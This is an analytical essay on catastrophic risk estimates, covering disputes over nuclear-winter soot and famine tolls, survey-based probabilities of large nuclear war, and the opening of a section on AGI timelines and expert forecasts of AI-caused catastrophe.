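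The last objection was that Reisner and colleagues had simulated dry air. Water vapor condensing in a rising plume releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher, but it also makes rain that washes soot out. Reisner and colleagues agreed that this needs more research. Tarshish and Romps simulated both kinds of plume in 2022 and found that dry ones were too cool by a factor of two or more to reach the stratosphere, while moist ones reached it. This is good evidence that the simulated Los Alamos fires lifted too little soot, though Tarshish and Romps didn't simulate how much the rain would remove.

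Robock and Toon's assumptions also have gaps. They assume that rain removes 20% of the soot, but Grilo traced that figure back through decades of citations without finding a clear basis for it. He thought the wildfire measurements that Toon cites were more consistent with 44%, though Toon told him that 20% was still his best guess. Using 44% would lower the soot by 30%, a small difference compared with the 68-fold disagreement.

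The American bombing of Japan in 1945 is a rough test of whether smoke from burning cities cools the climate. It burned 461 square kilometers of 69 cities in about six months. The 100 bombs in the India–Pakistan war would burn about 1,300 square kilometers. Robock looked for a drop in temperature after the 1945 fires and could not detect one, but the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature are too uncertain to rule one out.

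### A third model and the lifetime of the soot

Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modeled the same 100 fires at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory. They found that with 5 grams of fuel per square centimeter, hardly any soot reached the stratosphere, but with 16 grams the smoke rose high enough to cool the planet. ZME Science, a science news site, reported the cooling as 1 to 1.5°C for fires in dense cities and little or none for fires in suburbs. Toon's estimates for Indian and Pakistani cities are well above 16 grams.

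This supports Robock's claim that soot would rise from a dense city. It isn't independent evidence of how much soot there would be, because Wagman and colleagues took the 5 Tg figure from Robock's group.

They also found that the effects would last about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. The stratosphere takes about 8.5 years to lose 63% of its soot in Xia and colleagues' climate model, and about two years in Wagman's. A shorter winter would save lives later on, but it has less effect on a death toll that counts only deaths up to the end of Year 2. Grilo assumed 4.7 years, between the two, and calculated that the average amount of soot up to that date would be 85% of the starting amount. With Xia's model it would be 91%.

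Neither group's work is easy to check. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) notes that the Los Alamos data and code are not readily available, and that many of the studies predicting severe cooling come from a few researchers and share the same climate simulations. Estimates of how much modern cities would burn still range from too little for a nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one.

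### What the National Academies concluded

The U.S. Congress asked for an independent review, and in June 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, published it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves out radioactive fallout and sets out four wars for future studies to model:

- 2,000 warheads in a large exchange between major nuclear powers
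- 400 warheads in a moderate exchange
- 150 warheads in a war between regional powers
- a single detonation

The committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate the climate effects or death toll of any of these wars, so its work doesn't settle the soot dispute. But it gave reasons to doubt that a war would be as large as the largest in the literature. Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, while the committee thought they would more likely fire about half, partly because a country would keep weapons in reserve against others.

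The famine toll could be much lower if fewer weapons hit cities. Xia and colleagues' largest war puts 4,400 weapons on cities and 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. The committee's largest war uses 2,000 weapons, and not all of them would hit cities. Forecasters on Metaculus expected about a fifth of the nuclear weapons used in any war before 2050 to be aimed at cities, which would be 430 of the 2,000. Those 430 would produce about 15 Tg of soot if each produced as much as in Xia's largest war, or about 40 Tg if each produced as much as in the largest India–Pakistan war, where the targets are denser. By Xia's method, between about 13% and a third of humanity would then be without food, compared with 80% in Xia's largest war, even if Robock and Toon are right about soot.

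The National Academies committee considered knowledge of the climate system relatively solid and was most uncertain about the fires and how people would behave. It isn't clear how much fuel a modern city contains, because building materials have changed since the great urban fires of the past. Blast can put out flames or start new ones, and little is known about how rubble burns. The amount of soot produced by each kilogram of fuel is also very uncertain, and the committee called the removal of soot by rain a major unknown. Because these uncertainties compound, the committee thought researchers could not yet calculate precise outcomes for any war, and it recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models.

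### Who employs the researchers

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists in this debate have been split by employer since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories have a stake in the answer, because the ability to strike first is worth much less if even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it. Ross also criticizes laboratory scientists for not working with their civilian colleagues, but accepts that many of the uncertainties they point to are real.

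The pattern is a reason to want independent checks, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city makes. It also has exceptions, since Wagman and colleagues' results from Livermore partly support the university scientists. People on the other side can have aims of their own too. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, helps lead a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war. According to The Japan Times, he told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that such a war "would annihilate the human race". He said this before the panel had written its report, and none of the studies described here shows that a war would kill everyone.

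The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024, and the panel is due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). Its 21 members come from both sides of the soot dispute. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, who has written nuclear winter papers with Robock, among the members. In April 2026 the UN's disarmament chief still expected the final report in 2027 (Nakamitsu 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November, describes the assessment as still in progress, and the panel does not appear to have released any interim findings.

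### How much food people could still produce

Even if the soot rises, a failed harvest might kill fewer people than Xia and colleagues calculate. The simplest responses use food that already exists. In the 47 Tg war, there would be enough for everyone if people shared food equally, wasted none at home and ate the grain now fed to animals (see the previous section). On the same assumptions, the 150 Tg war would leave only 1,080 calories per person a day, which is less than the body burns at rest. A straight line between these two results suggests that the measures would be enough up to about 84 Tg.

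Stored food would also help. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all of it in the first year. Jehn puts the world's stocks at about three-quarters of a year's supply, so with strict rationing they could cover more than a third of needs in each of the first two years.

Beyond 84 Tg, people would need new sources of food. At 150 Tg, these would have to supply about 830 calories per person a day to reach Xia's ration of 1,911. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that worked with Jehn on his review, studies ways to produce this food. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops to places that used to be too warm for them, or build greenhouses in regions that stay mild. Coastal countries could grow seaweed, and factories could turn wood fiber into sugar or grow edible microbes on methane or hydrogen. ALLFED calls these resilient foods because they could replace much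 of the food that ordinary farming would lose in a global disaster.

Rivers and colleagues modeled a response to nuclear winter in 2024, with trade continuing and countries adapting quickly and on a large scale. In Jehn's summary of the results, many and possibly all of the famine deaths were preventable. Jehn and ALLFED conclude that it would be physically possible for humanity to grow enough food in a nuclear winter with current technology. The hard part would be expanding production in time and sharing the food.

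Grilo adds that Xia's ration may be higher than people need to survive. In 2015 the Central African Republic had a reported food supply of 1,729 calories per person a day, and about 0.06% of its people died of nutritional deficiencies that year. A reviewer of his work replied that official figures miss smuggled food, and that people died on diets of about 1,700 calories in the Second World War. Both points seem fair, and I think some people would probably die over two years on a ration a little below 1,911 calories a day, but nowhere near all of them.

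### Why the response might fail

These results show what people could achieve by cooperating, but there are good reasons to expect them to achieve much less. Jehn points to the rice crisis of 2007–2008, when one country's export ban led others to impose their own, though the world faced nothing like the shortages that would follow a nuclear war. He also cites work showing that even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt the food trade. Nearly two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, so a series of bans would quickly leave many of them short. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

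Farms depend on industry as well as weather. A war that destroyed factories in the main industrial countries would cut supplies of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Jehn cites an estimate that losing such supplies could reduce harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the damage from cold and darkness. Losing industry would also make it harder to build greenhouses and bioreactors. Deep frost could break water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

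No one has shown that the crops would grow as the models predict, either. Researchers have not calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and the first growth-chamber trials, by Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED, are not finished. Poor countries might not be able to buy resilient foods even if rich countries produced them.

In 2016, ALLFED's co-founder David Denkenberger estimated that resilient foods had a 0.1–1% chance of feeding everyone who would otherwise starve, given the preparation that existed then. He thought a program of planning, research and development, costing about $70 million, would raise the chance to 7–70%. These are guesses, and a response could save many people without feeding everyone. Still, they suggest that estimates of deaths in the next few years should not rely on resilient foods to prevent most of them.

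They also suggest that preparing is cheap. On Grilo's low estimate of famine deaths, the $70 million would save lives for about $29 each. He suspected that Denkenberger's figures were very optimistic and guessed that the true cost per life saved was within about a factor of ten of that for GiveWell's charities.

### Why two estimates differ fiftyfold

Two estimates of deaths from nuclear famine show how much these disputes matter. Grilo calculated that Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 estimate, with his updated population figure, implies 630 million expected deaths before 2050, counting only wars between the United States and Russia. His own estimate, which covers wars between any countries, is 12.9 million. The table shows where the difference comes from.

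| Input | Rodriguez | Grilo | Effect on Rodriguez's total relative to Grilo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one nuclear attack before 2050 | 9.4% (United States–Russia) | 32% (any countries) | 0.29 times |
| Chance that it becomes a large war | Treated as 100% | 10.3% | 9.7 times |
| Share of people who starve in a large war | 76% | 4.4% | 17 times |
| Expected famine deaths before 2050 | 630 million | 12.9 million | 49 times |

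The second row looks like a mistake in Rodriguez's calculation. Her 9.4% is the chance that at least one weapon explodes, as Grilo confirmed with her, but she applies it to a death toll that only a large war could cause. Using Grilo's 10.3% would lower her total to about 65 million. That may be somewhat too low, because a war between the United States and Russia is probably more likely to escalate than other nuclear wars.

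Rodriguez and Grilo give similar estimates of the soot but very different estimates of how many people it would starve. Rodriguez expected about 30 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia, and Grilo expects 22 Tg from a large war, with about 450 weapons hitting cities. Xia and colleagues' results imply that 30 Tg would leave about 24% of humanity without food, about a third of the 76% that Rodriguez estimated three years before their study. For 22 Tg, their results imply about 18%, four times Grilo's 4.4%.

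Grilo's share is lower mainly because he assumes that trade continues, that people eat all the grain now fed to animals, and that households waste nothing. He doesn't expect all of this to happen. He uses it as a rough stand-in for everything that could make famine better or worse, and says he isn't confident that the two sides cancel out. He also excludes famine caused by destroyed infrastructure, including any resulting breakdown of trade. If trade stopped completely and his other assumptions stayed the same, his total would rise from 12.9 million to about 28 million.

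Grilo's figure of 22 Tg of soot is a compromise between Reisner's and Toon's assumptions. Giving all the weight to Reisner's multiplies his expected deaths by 0.121, to 1.6 million, while giving it all to Toon's multiplies them by 8.27, to 107 million. The gap in his model should be even wider, because he assumes that famine begins only above 11 Tg. Under Reisner's assumptions, reaching that level would take about 8,800 explosions, nearly every warhead Grilo expects to exist. Under Toon's, it would take about 130. Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance that a nuclear war, once begun, would involve at least 100 explosions, so under Toon's assumptions many of the wars that Grilo treats as harmless to the climate would cause famine.

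Grilo's method of combining the two soot figures also lowers the result. He takes their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is much closer to the lower figure. But expected deaths are an average over the possibilities. If Reisner and Toon are equally likely to be right, the expected toll is halfway between 1.6 million and 107 million, or about 54 million. Grilo considered a method that would have given a higher average but worried that extreme and implausible amounts of soot would dominate the result. But in a later calculation, he used a wide range of possible values whose average was slightly above Toon's figure.

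With one correction each, Rodriguez's estimate falls to about 65 million expected deaths and Grilo's rises to about 54 million. They agree partly by luck, because Rodriguez's now combines a 1% chance of a large war with a toll of 6.7 billion, while Grilo's combines a 3.3% chance with a toll of 1.6 billion. Still, the agreement suggests that Rodriguez's original estimate was too high and Grilo's too low.

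Neither figure includes people killed by the explosions. Grilo guesses that a large war would kill about 340 million people directly, which adds 11 million expected deaths before 2050. His total becomes about 13 million with Reisner's soot estimate and 118 million with Toon's. The second total is about nine times the first, a much smaller ratio than without the direct deaths.

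## How likely a large nuclear war is in a given year

The two corrected famine estimates in the previous section assume a 1% and a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war before 2050. Nobody can calculate these probabilities by counting past wars, because no war has killed even a million people with nuclear weapons. Scouras (2019) notes in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* that estimates of the likelihood depend largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. History can narrow that range a little, and forecasters with relevant knowledge or a good track record can perhaps narrow it further.

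### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 5%, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.95^81, or 1.6%. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance would be 44%, and at 0.25% it would be 82%. Statisticians often doubt a hypothesis under which the actual outcome had less than a 5% chance. By that standard, the yearly risk has probably been below about 3.6%.

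The record is much less useful for choosing between lower estimates. The chance of going 81 years without a large nuclear war is 82% if the yearly risk is 0.25%, and 96% if it is 0.05%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should now put 54% on the lower one. Another 81 years without such a war would raise that only to 58%.

Some people estimate a single probability from the record. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, adds one imaginary year with a nuclear war and one without to the 81 real years. That gives 1 in 83, or 1.2% a year. A common alternative adds half a year of each and gives 0.6%. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the number of imaginary years is arbitrary and changing it halves the estimate. Both figures also cover any nuclear war, including one with a single small bomb.

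The calculation assumes that every year was equally dangerous, which is surely wrong. Only one country had nuclear weapons until 1949, and arsenals, alliances and warning systems have changed a great deal since. A selection effect also biases the record, since nobody could study it after a war that killed everyone. This matters less here because even the worst war in the famine studies leaves over a billion people alive to study the record.

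### Crises and false alarms

Much of the risk of nuclear war since 1945 may have come in a few weeks. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists four occasions when nuclear-armed states may have moved closer to nuclear war: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Ukraine in 2022, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban Missile Crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years with a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year.

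Kennedy knew his own side's thinking far better than the Soviet Union's, so his guess is weak evidence. If all four crises had been as dangerous as he thought Cuba was, the chance of getting through them without a nuclear war would have been 20%. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance would have been 66%. The peaceful outcomes are therefore evidence for the lower risk, but only by a factor of about three.

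In 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if the war in Ukraine took a particular turn. Bunn gives the condition as a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account, in which the estimate was that Putin would use tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, if Russian troops were encircled in Kherson. On either account, the overall chance of nuclear use that year was below 50% unless the condition was certain to arise, and the chance of a large war was lower still.

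War could also start by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and in 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a missile. In March 2022 Metaculus recruited 13 of its best forecasters to assess the danger from the war in Ukraine. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* counts at least two incidents in 50 years that could have led to nuclear escalation, a rate of 4% a year.

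To turn false alarms into a risk of war, a simple model multiplies three numbers:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that leaders believe one × chance that they then launch

Suppose there is a 4% chance of a serious false alarm each year, leaders would believe 20% of these alarms, and they would launch in 25% of the cases they believed. The last two percentages are invented. The risk from false alarms would then be 0.2% a year, or 0.02% if leaders believed only 2% of them. A model like this makes the assumptions easy to see and debate, but we can't estimate those two percentages from history, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 could have been lucky escapes, or they could show that people catch such mistakes. The Metaculus forecasters thought a false alarm would be more dangerous when tensions were already high, so multiplying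 averages from calm years would understate the risk in a crisis.

### The 2024 survey

The best available forecasts come from the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network that supplied the policy estimates discussed earlier. Between March and May 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They also asked 401 members of the American public. Five years is long enough to include most deaths from a famine.

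The experts had at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on this survey and the later one about policies, and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, which is a weakness in a survey about wars that might start there.

| Group | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Yearly rate implied by the median |
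|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

The yearly rates come from spreading each forecast evenly over the nearly 21 years from the survey to the start of 2045. A later article that uses the same survey gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters in its abstract, which appears in the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025).

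Participants with higher forecasts mentioned current conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with lower forecasts pointed to the decades without nuclear use and to leaders' strong interest in avoiding a war that would destroy their own countries. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

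It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolve within six months. Experts know more about arsenals and doctrine, but they may have entered the field because the danger worried them. Kwong and colleagues note that specialists in earlier studies tended to be more pessimistic than skilled forecasters about events in their own field. The record since 1945 fits 0.05% a year only slightly better than 0.25%, so it doesn't settle the matter.

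The median may also be the wrong summary for counting expected deaths. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, which together with the reported spread of the answers implies that the average forecast must have been roughly 9% or higher, or about 0.45% a year. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the number to use. Williams and colleagues preferred the median partly because a few extreme answers can't move it much, and some of the very high answers may reflect carelessness with probabilities. I would keep 0.25% as the estimate but treat 0.45% as a reason to think it might be too low.

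### Which war the experts had in mind

Williams and colleagues also asked which conflict would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. A conflict between Russia and NATO narrowly ranked first overall. Its median answer was 25% among experts who chose to answer detailed questions about that conflict and 20% among the others. The corresponding figures were 28% and 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% and 15% for India and Pakistan, and 15% and 10% for China and the United States.

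A war between Russia and NATO therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the experts' 5%, or about 0.06% a year. The famine estimate of five billion deaths is for a war between the United States, its allies and Russia with thousands of weapons, so applying it to the whole 5% would treat a Korean or South Asian war as if it were just as large.

The forecasts also depended on what might happen before 2030. The median expert gave a 5% chance that more than 500 people would die in fighting between Russia and the United States within a year, and would triple the estimate if that happened. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and would raise the estimate 2.3-fold if it occurred. Iran acquiring nuclear weapons also got a 25% chance, and would raise the estimate by half. The increases reflect both what each event would cause and what it would reveal about the existing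 risk. For example, a war over Taiwan would also be a sign that deterrence was weaker than people had thought.

### Earlier surveys

Earlier expert forecasts of this kind mostly gave higher yearly rates. Williams and colleagues collected the results in the table. They reported the last one as 5% over 25 years, which is converted here to 0.2% a year.

| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
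|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (Tetlock) | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047, beyond a warning shot | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997 (Tetlock) | Same | 23 non-experts | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005 (Lugar) | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 (PS21) | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War (about 80 million deaths) | 50 security experts | 5% within 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.2% or 0.45% |

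The last row has two figures because Williams and colleagues describe the 2015 result differently in their text and their table. The 2015 question required tens of millions of deaths, whereas a single bomb would have counted as a nuclear attack in 2005, so the drop from 2.2% in 2005 to either figure doesn't mean that experts had become less worried.

Events since then have not shown these forecasts to be wrong. The 2005 experts gave an 80% chance of no attack in the next ten years, and there was none. The 1997 experts' rate implies an 18% chance of nuclear use in the 29 years since, so no use was the more likely outcome.

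Philip Tetlock, who ran the 1997 survey and later helped discover superforecasters, has tested whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead. For *Long range subjective probability* (2016), he and his colleagues deliberately chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well, such as whether borders would move and which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. These things change slowly and have known causes. Nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear war, so the tests give little reason to trust forecasts of one.

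### One bomb, ten million deaths or a full exchange

A nuclear war that kills ten million people is much less likely than the use of a single weapon, and a full exchange between the United States and Russia is even less likely. News reports and even careful studies often fail to distinguish these events. The next table gives forecasts for several thresholds. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes the 2023 forecast among others, and the last row comes from the 2022 tournament that also covered AI.

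| Event | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear detonation other than a test | Metaculus users, 2023: 31% before 2035 | 3.1% |
| A Russian weapon kills someone outside Russia | Metaculus professionals, March 2022: 2% by the end of 2022 | 2.6% |
| The United States and Russia each launch at least 100 warheads at the other side | Metaculus professionals, March 2022: 0.35% by the end of 2022 | 0.45% |
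| More than 10 million deaths | 2024 survey: experts 5%, superforecasters 1%, by 2045 | 0.25%, 0.05% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2022 tournament: experts 3.4%, superforecasters 1.8%, by 2050 | 0.12%, 0.06% |

The 3.1% in the first row consists mostly of small events. Even the "full-scale" exchange in the third row could involve as few as 200 warheads, less than a twentieth of the 4,400 weapons in the war that causes five billion famine deaths. Multiplying 3.1% by five billion would therefore overstate expected deaths, giving 155 million a year, about two and a half times current annual deaths from all causes.

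*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* shows how easily estimates for different kinds of war get mixed together. It cites Metaculus forecasts of around 20–45% for a world war, and the 2022 tournament's 2% chance of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. It then picks a figure between them, 10%, for the chance of a nuclear war between great powers. A world war might not be nuclear, and a nuclear war between great powers might kill less than a tenth of humanity, so the true figure could well lie between the two forecasts, but there is no reason to expect it to be near the middle.

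The rows are not fully consistent. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a higher yearly rate for a war killing at least 800 million people than those of 2024 gave for one killing 10 million. The larger war can't be more likely, because it would also count as a war killing 10 million. The two groups answered different questions two years apart, and the March 2022 forecasts came a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. So a twofold or threefold difference between rows may mean very little.

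### From first use to a large war

Asking the same people about both events is safer. The Metaculus professionals gave a 2% chance of a deadly Russian detonation and a 0.35% chance of a full exchange, which implies that about one in six such detonations would lead to a full exchange.

In the 2024 survey, experts and superforecasters estimated how a nuclear detonation outside a test would change their forecasts of a catastrophe. The detonation could be deliberate (leaders attack with accurate information), inadvertent (they attack because they wrongly believe they are already under attack) or accidental (a weapon explodes without any order). If someone deliberately detonated a weapon before 2030, the median expert would quadruple their forecast, from 5% to about 20%, and the median superforecaster would multiply theirs by 6.7, from 1% to about 7%. Both groups would triple their forecasts after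 an inadvertent detonation. An accident would leave the median forecast unchanged, though about 15% of participants would lower theirs because they thought the shock might lead governments to take more care.

These figures suggest between a 1 in 15 and a 1 in 5 chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon would be followed by a large war. Grilo's 10.3%, from the previous section, falls inside that range. All of these estimates imply that most nuclear use would stop short of a catastrophe.

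The experts' answers about the years before 2030, however, don't fit a steady yearly rate. The median expert put the chance before 2030 at 1% for a deliberate detonation, 1.3% for an inadvertent one and 1% for an accident. Multiplying each by the chance that a catastrophe follows, then adding the results, gives about 0.4%. A catastrophe before 2030 has to begin with one of these events, so its chance can't be higher than that. Yet a steady 0.25% a year would give 1.4% by 2030. Perhaps the experts expect most of the danger to come later. More likely, medians from separate questions don't combine well, and a yearly rate derived from the 5% is less precise than it looks.

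### How much experts disagree about escalation

Kwong and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied escalation more directly. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops on possible US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop covered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

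From there a crisis could pass five thresholds: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also add jumps, such as one straight from an alert to an attack on the United States. Kwong and colleagues then multiplied these probabilities along each path to get the chance that the crisis would end at each threshold.

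For one of the crises with China, estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis recurred every second, an all-out war would occur after 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Participants' estimates were also unrelated to their expertise, whereas in the 2024 survey the median expert's forecast was five times the median superforecaster's.

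Some of the disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another has happened). But Kwong and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to real differences of opinion about how a war would unfold. People who said they were very unsure how a crisis might escalate still gave, on average, a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the path they considered most likely. For every crisis, they disagreed about which path was most likely.

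The spread of twenty orders of magnitude between the estimates matters less for expected deaths than it seems to. One participant's answer of an all-out war every 11 seconds means a chance of about 9% per crisis. If that participant and the most optimistic one are equally likely to be right, the average is about 4.5%, whether the optimist's figure is one in a billion or one in a billion billion. The average therefore depends mainly on whether the highest estimates are reasonable. All of these estimates are per crisis, so converting them to a yearly risk would also require knowing how often such crises occur, which the workshops didn't cover.

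The participants did agree on some things. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after regional use by the adversary, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to stop after a strike on an American state. This fits the other forecasts, which suggest that most nuclear use would not become a large war. But Kwong and colleagues counted a test or demonstration outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, which makes it easier to be optimistic about what follows.

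### Since the survey

Several developments since 2024 point toward greater danger. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. But the institute reported that states were moving weapons from storage onto missiles and aircraft, and it expects the total to start rising. Its director listed the breakdown of strategic arms control among the worrying signs. Bunn describes the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as including the first large-scale air combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

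Neither the Doomsday Clock nor recent polling gives a new probability of nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue puts the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, but the clock is a symbol of danger, and nobody can convert its seconds into a chance of war. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reports a February 2026 Politico poll in which American, Canadian, French and British respondents thought a third world war more likely than not within five years. The question was not about nuclear weapons, and public opinion on such things changes quickly. The share of Americans who thought a nuclear war at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% two years later.

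No expert survey of this size seems to have replaced the one from 2024. As of October 2026, a Lancet commission on threats to health still took its odds of human extinction from the 2022 tournament because there was no historical record to model, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026).

The 2024 answers give some idea of how far to adjust the forecasts for later events. The median expert would have raised the forecast by about 40% after fighting between India and Pakistan that killed more than 500 people in a year, while the median superforecaster would not have changed it. The experts would have tripled it only after a war between Russia and a NATO country or the use of a nuclear weapon. Doubling the 2024 forecasts therefore seems generous. That would put the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% using the experts' median and 0.1% using the superforecasters', so the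 choice of group would still affect the estimate more than anything that has happened since 2024.

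## How likely AI is to kill a large share of people now alive

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ much more than the fivefold gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters. The disagreement is easier to follow if we split the estimate into three factors:

expected deaths = chance that powerful enough AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does × share of people killed × 8.2 billion

Multiplying invented values of 60%, 10% and 50% gives the average person a 3% risk of death, or about 250 million expected deaths. Most published forecasts cover only one or two of these three factors.

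### When AI might become powerful enough

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

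The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. METR, a research group, measures AI by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks it can complete. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was most of the progress expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

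Some well-known researchers expect powerful AI much sooner. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything.

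Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil said he mainly disagreed with both Kokotajlo and Christiano about a feedback loop in software. Better AI systems would make AI research more efficient, and that research would produce still better systems, without needing more chips or much new data. If the loop ran long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

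That gap matters a lot for forecasts of deaths before 2030. It matters less over several decades, because Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, when most people alive today will still be living.

Among the named forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AI timelines* (2026), all but one of those who changed their timelines in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Typical experts have moved less. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2047. The panel gave similar dates three years later, although its definition is stricter.

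### How likely a catastrophe would be

In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

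| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

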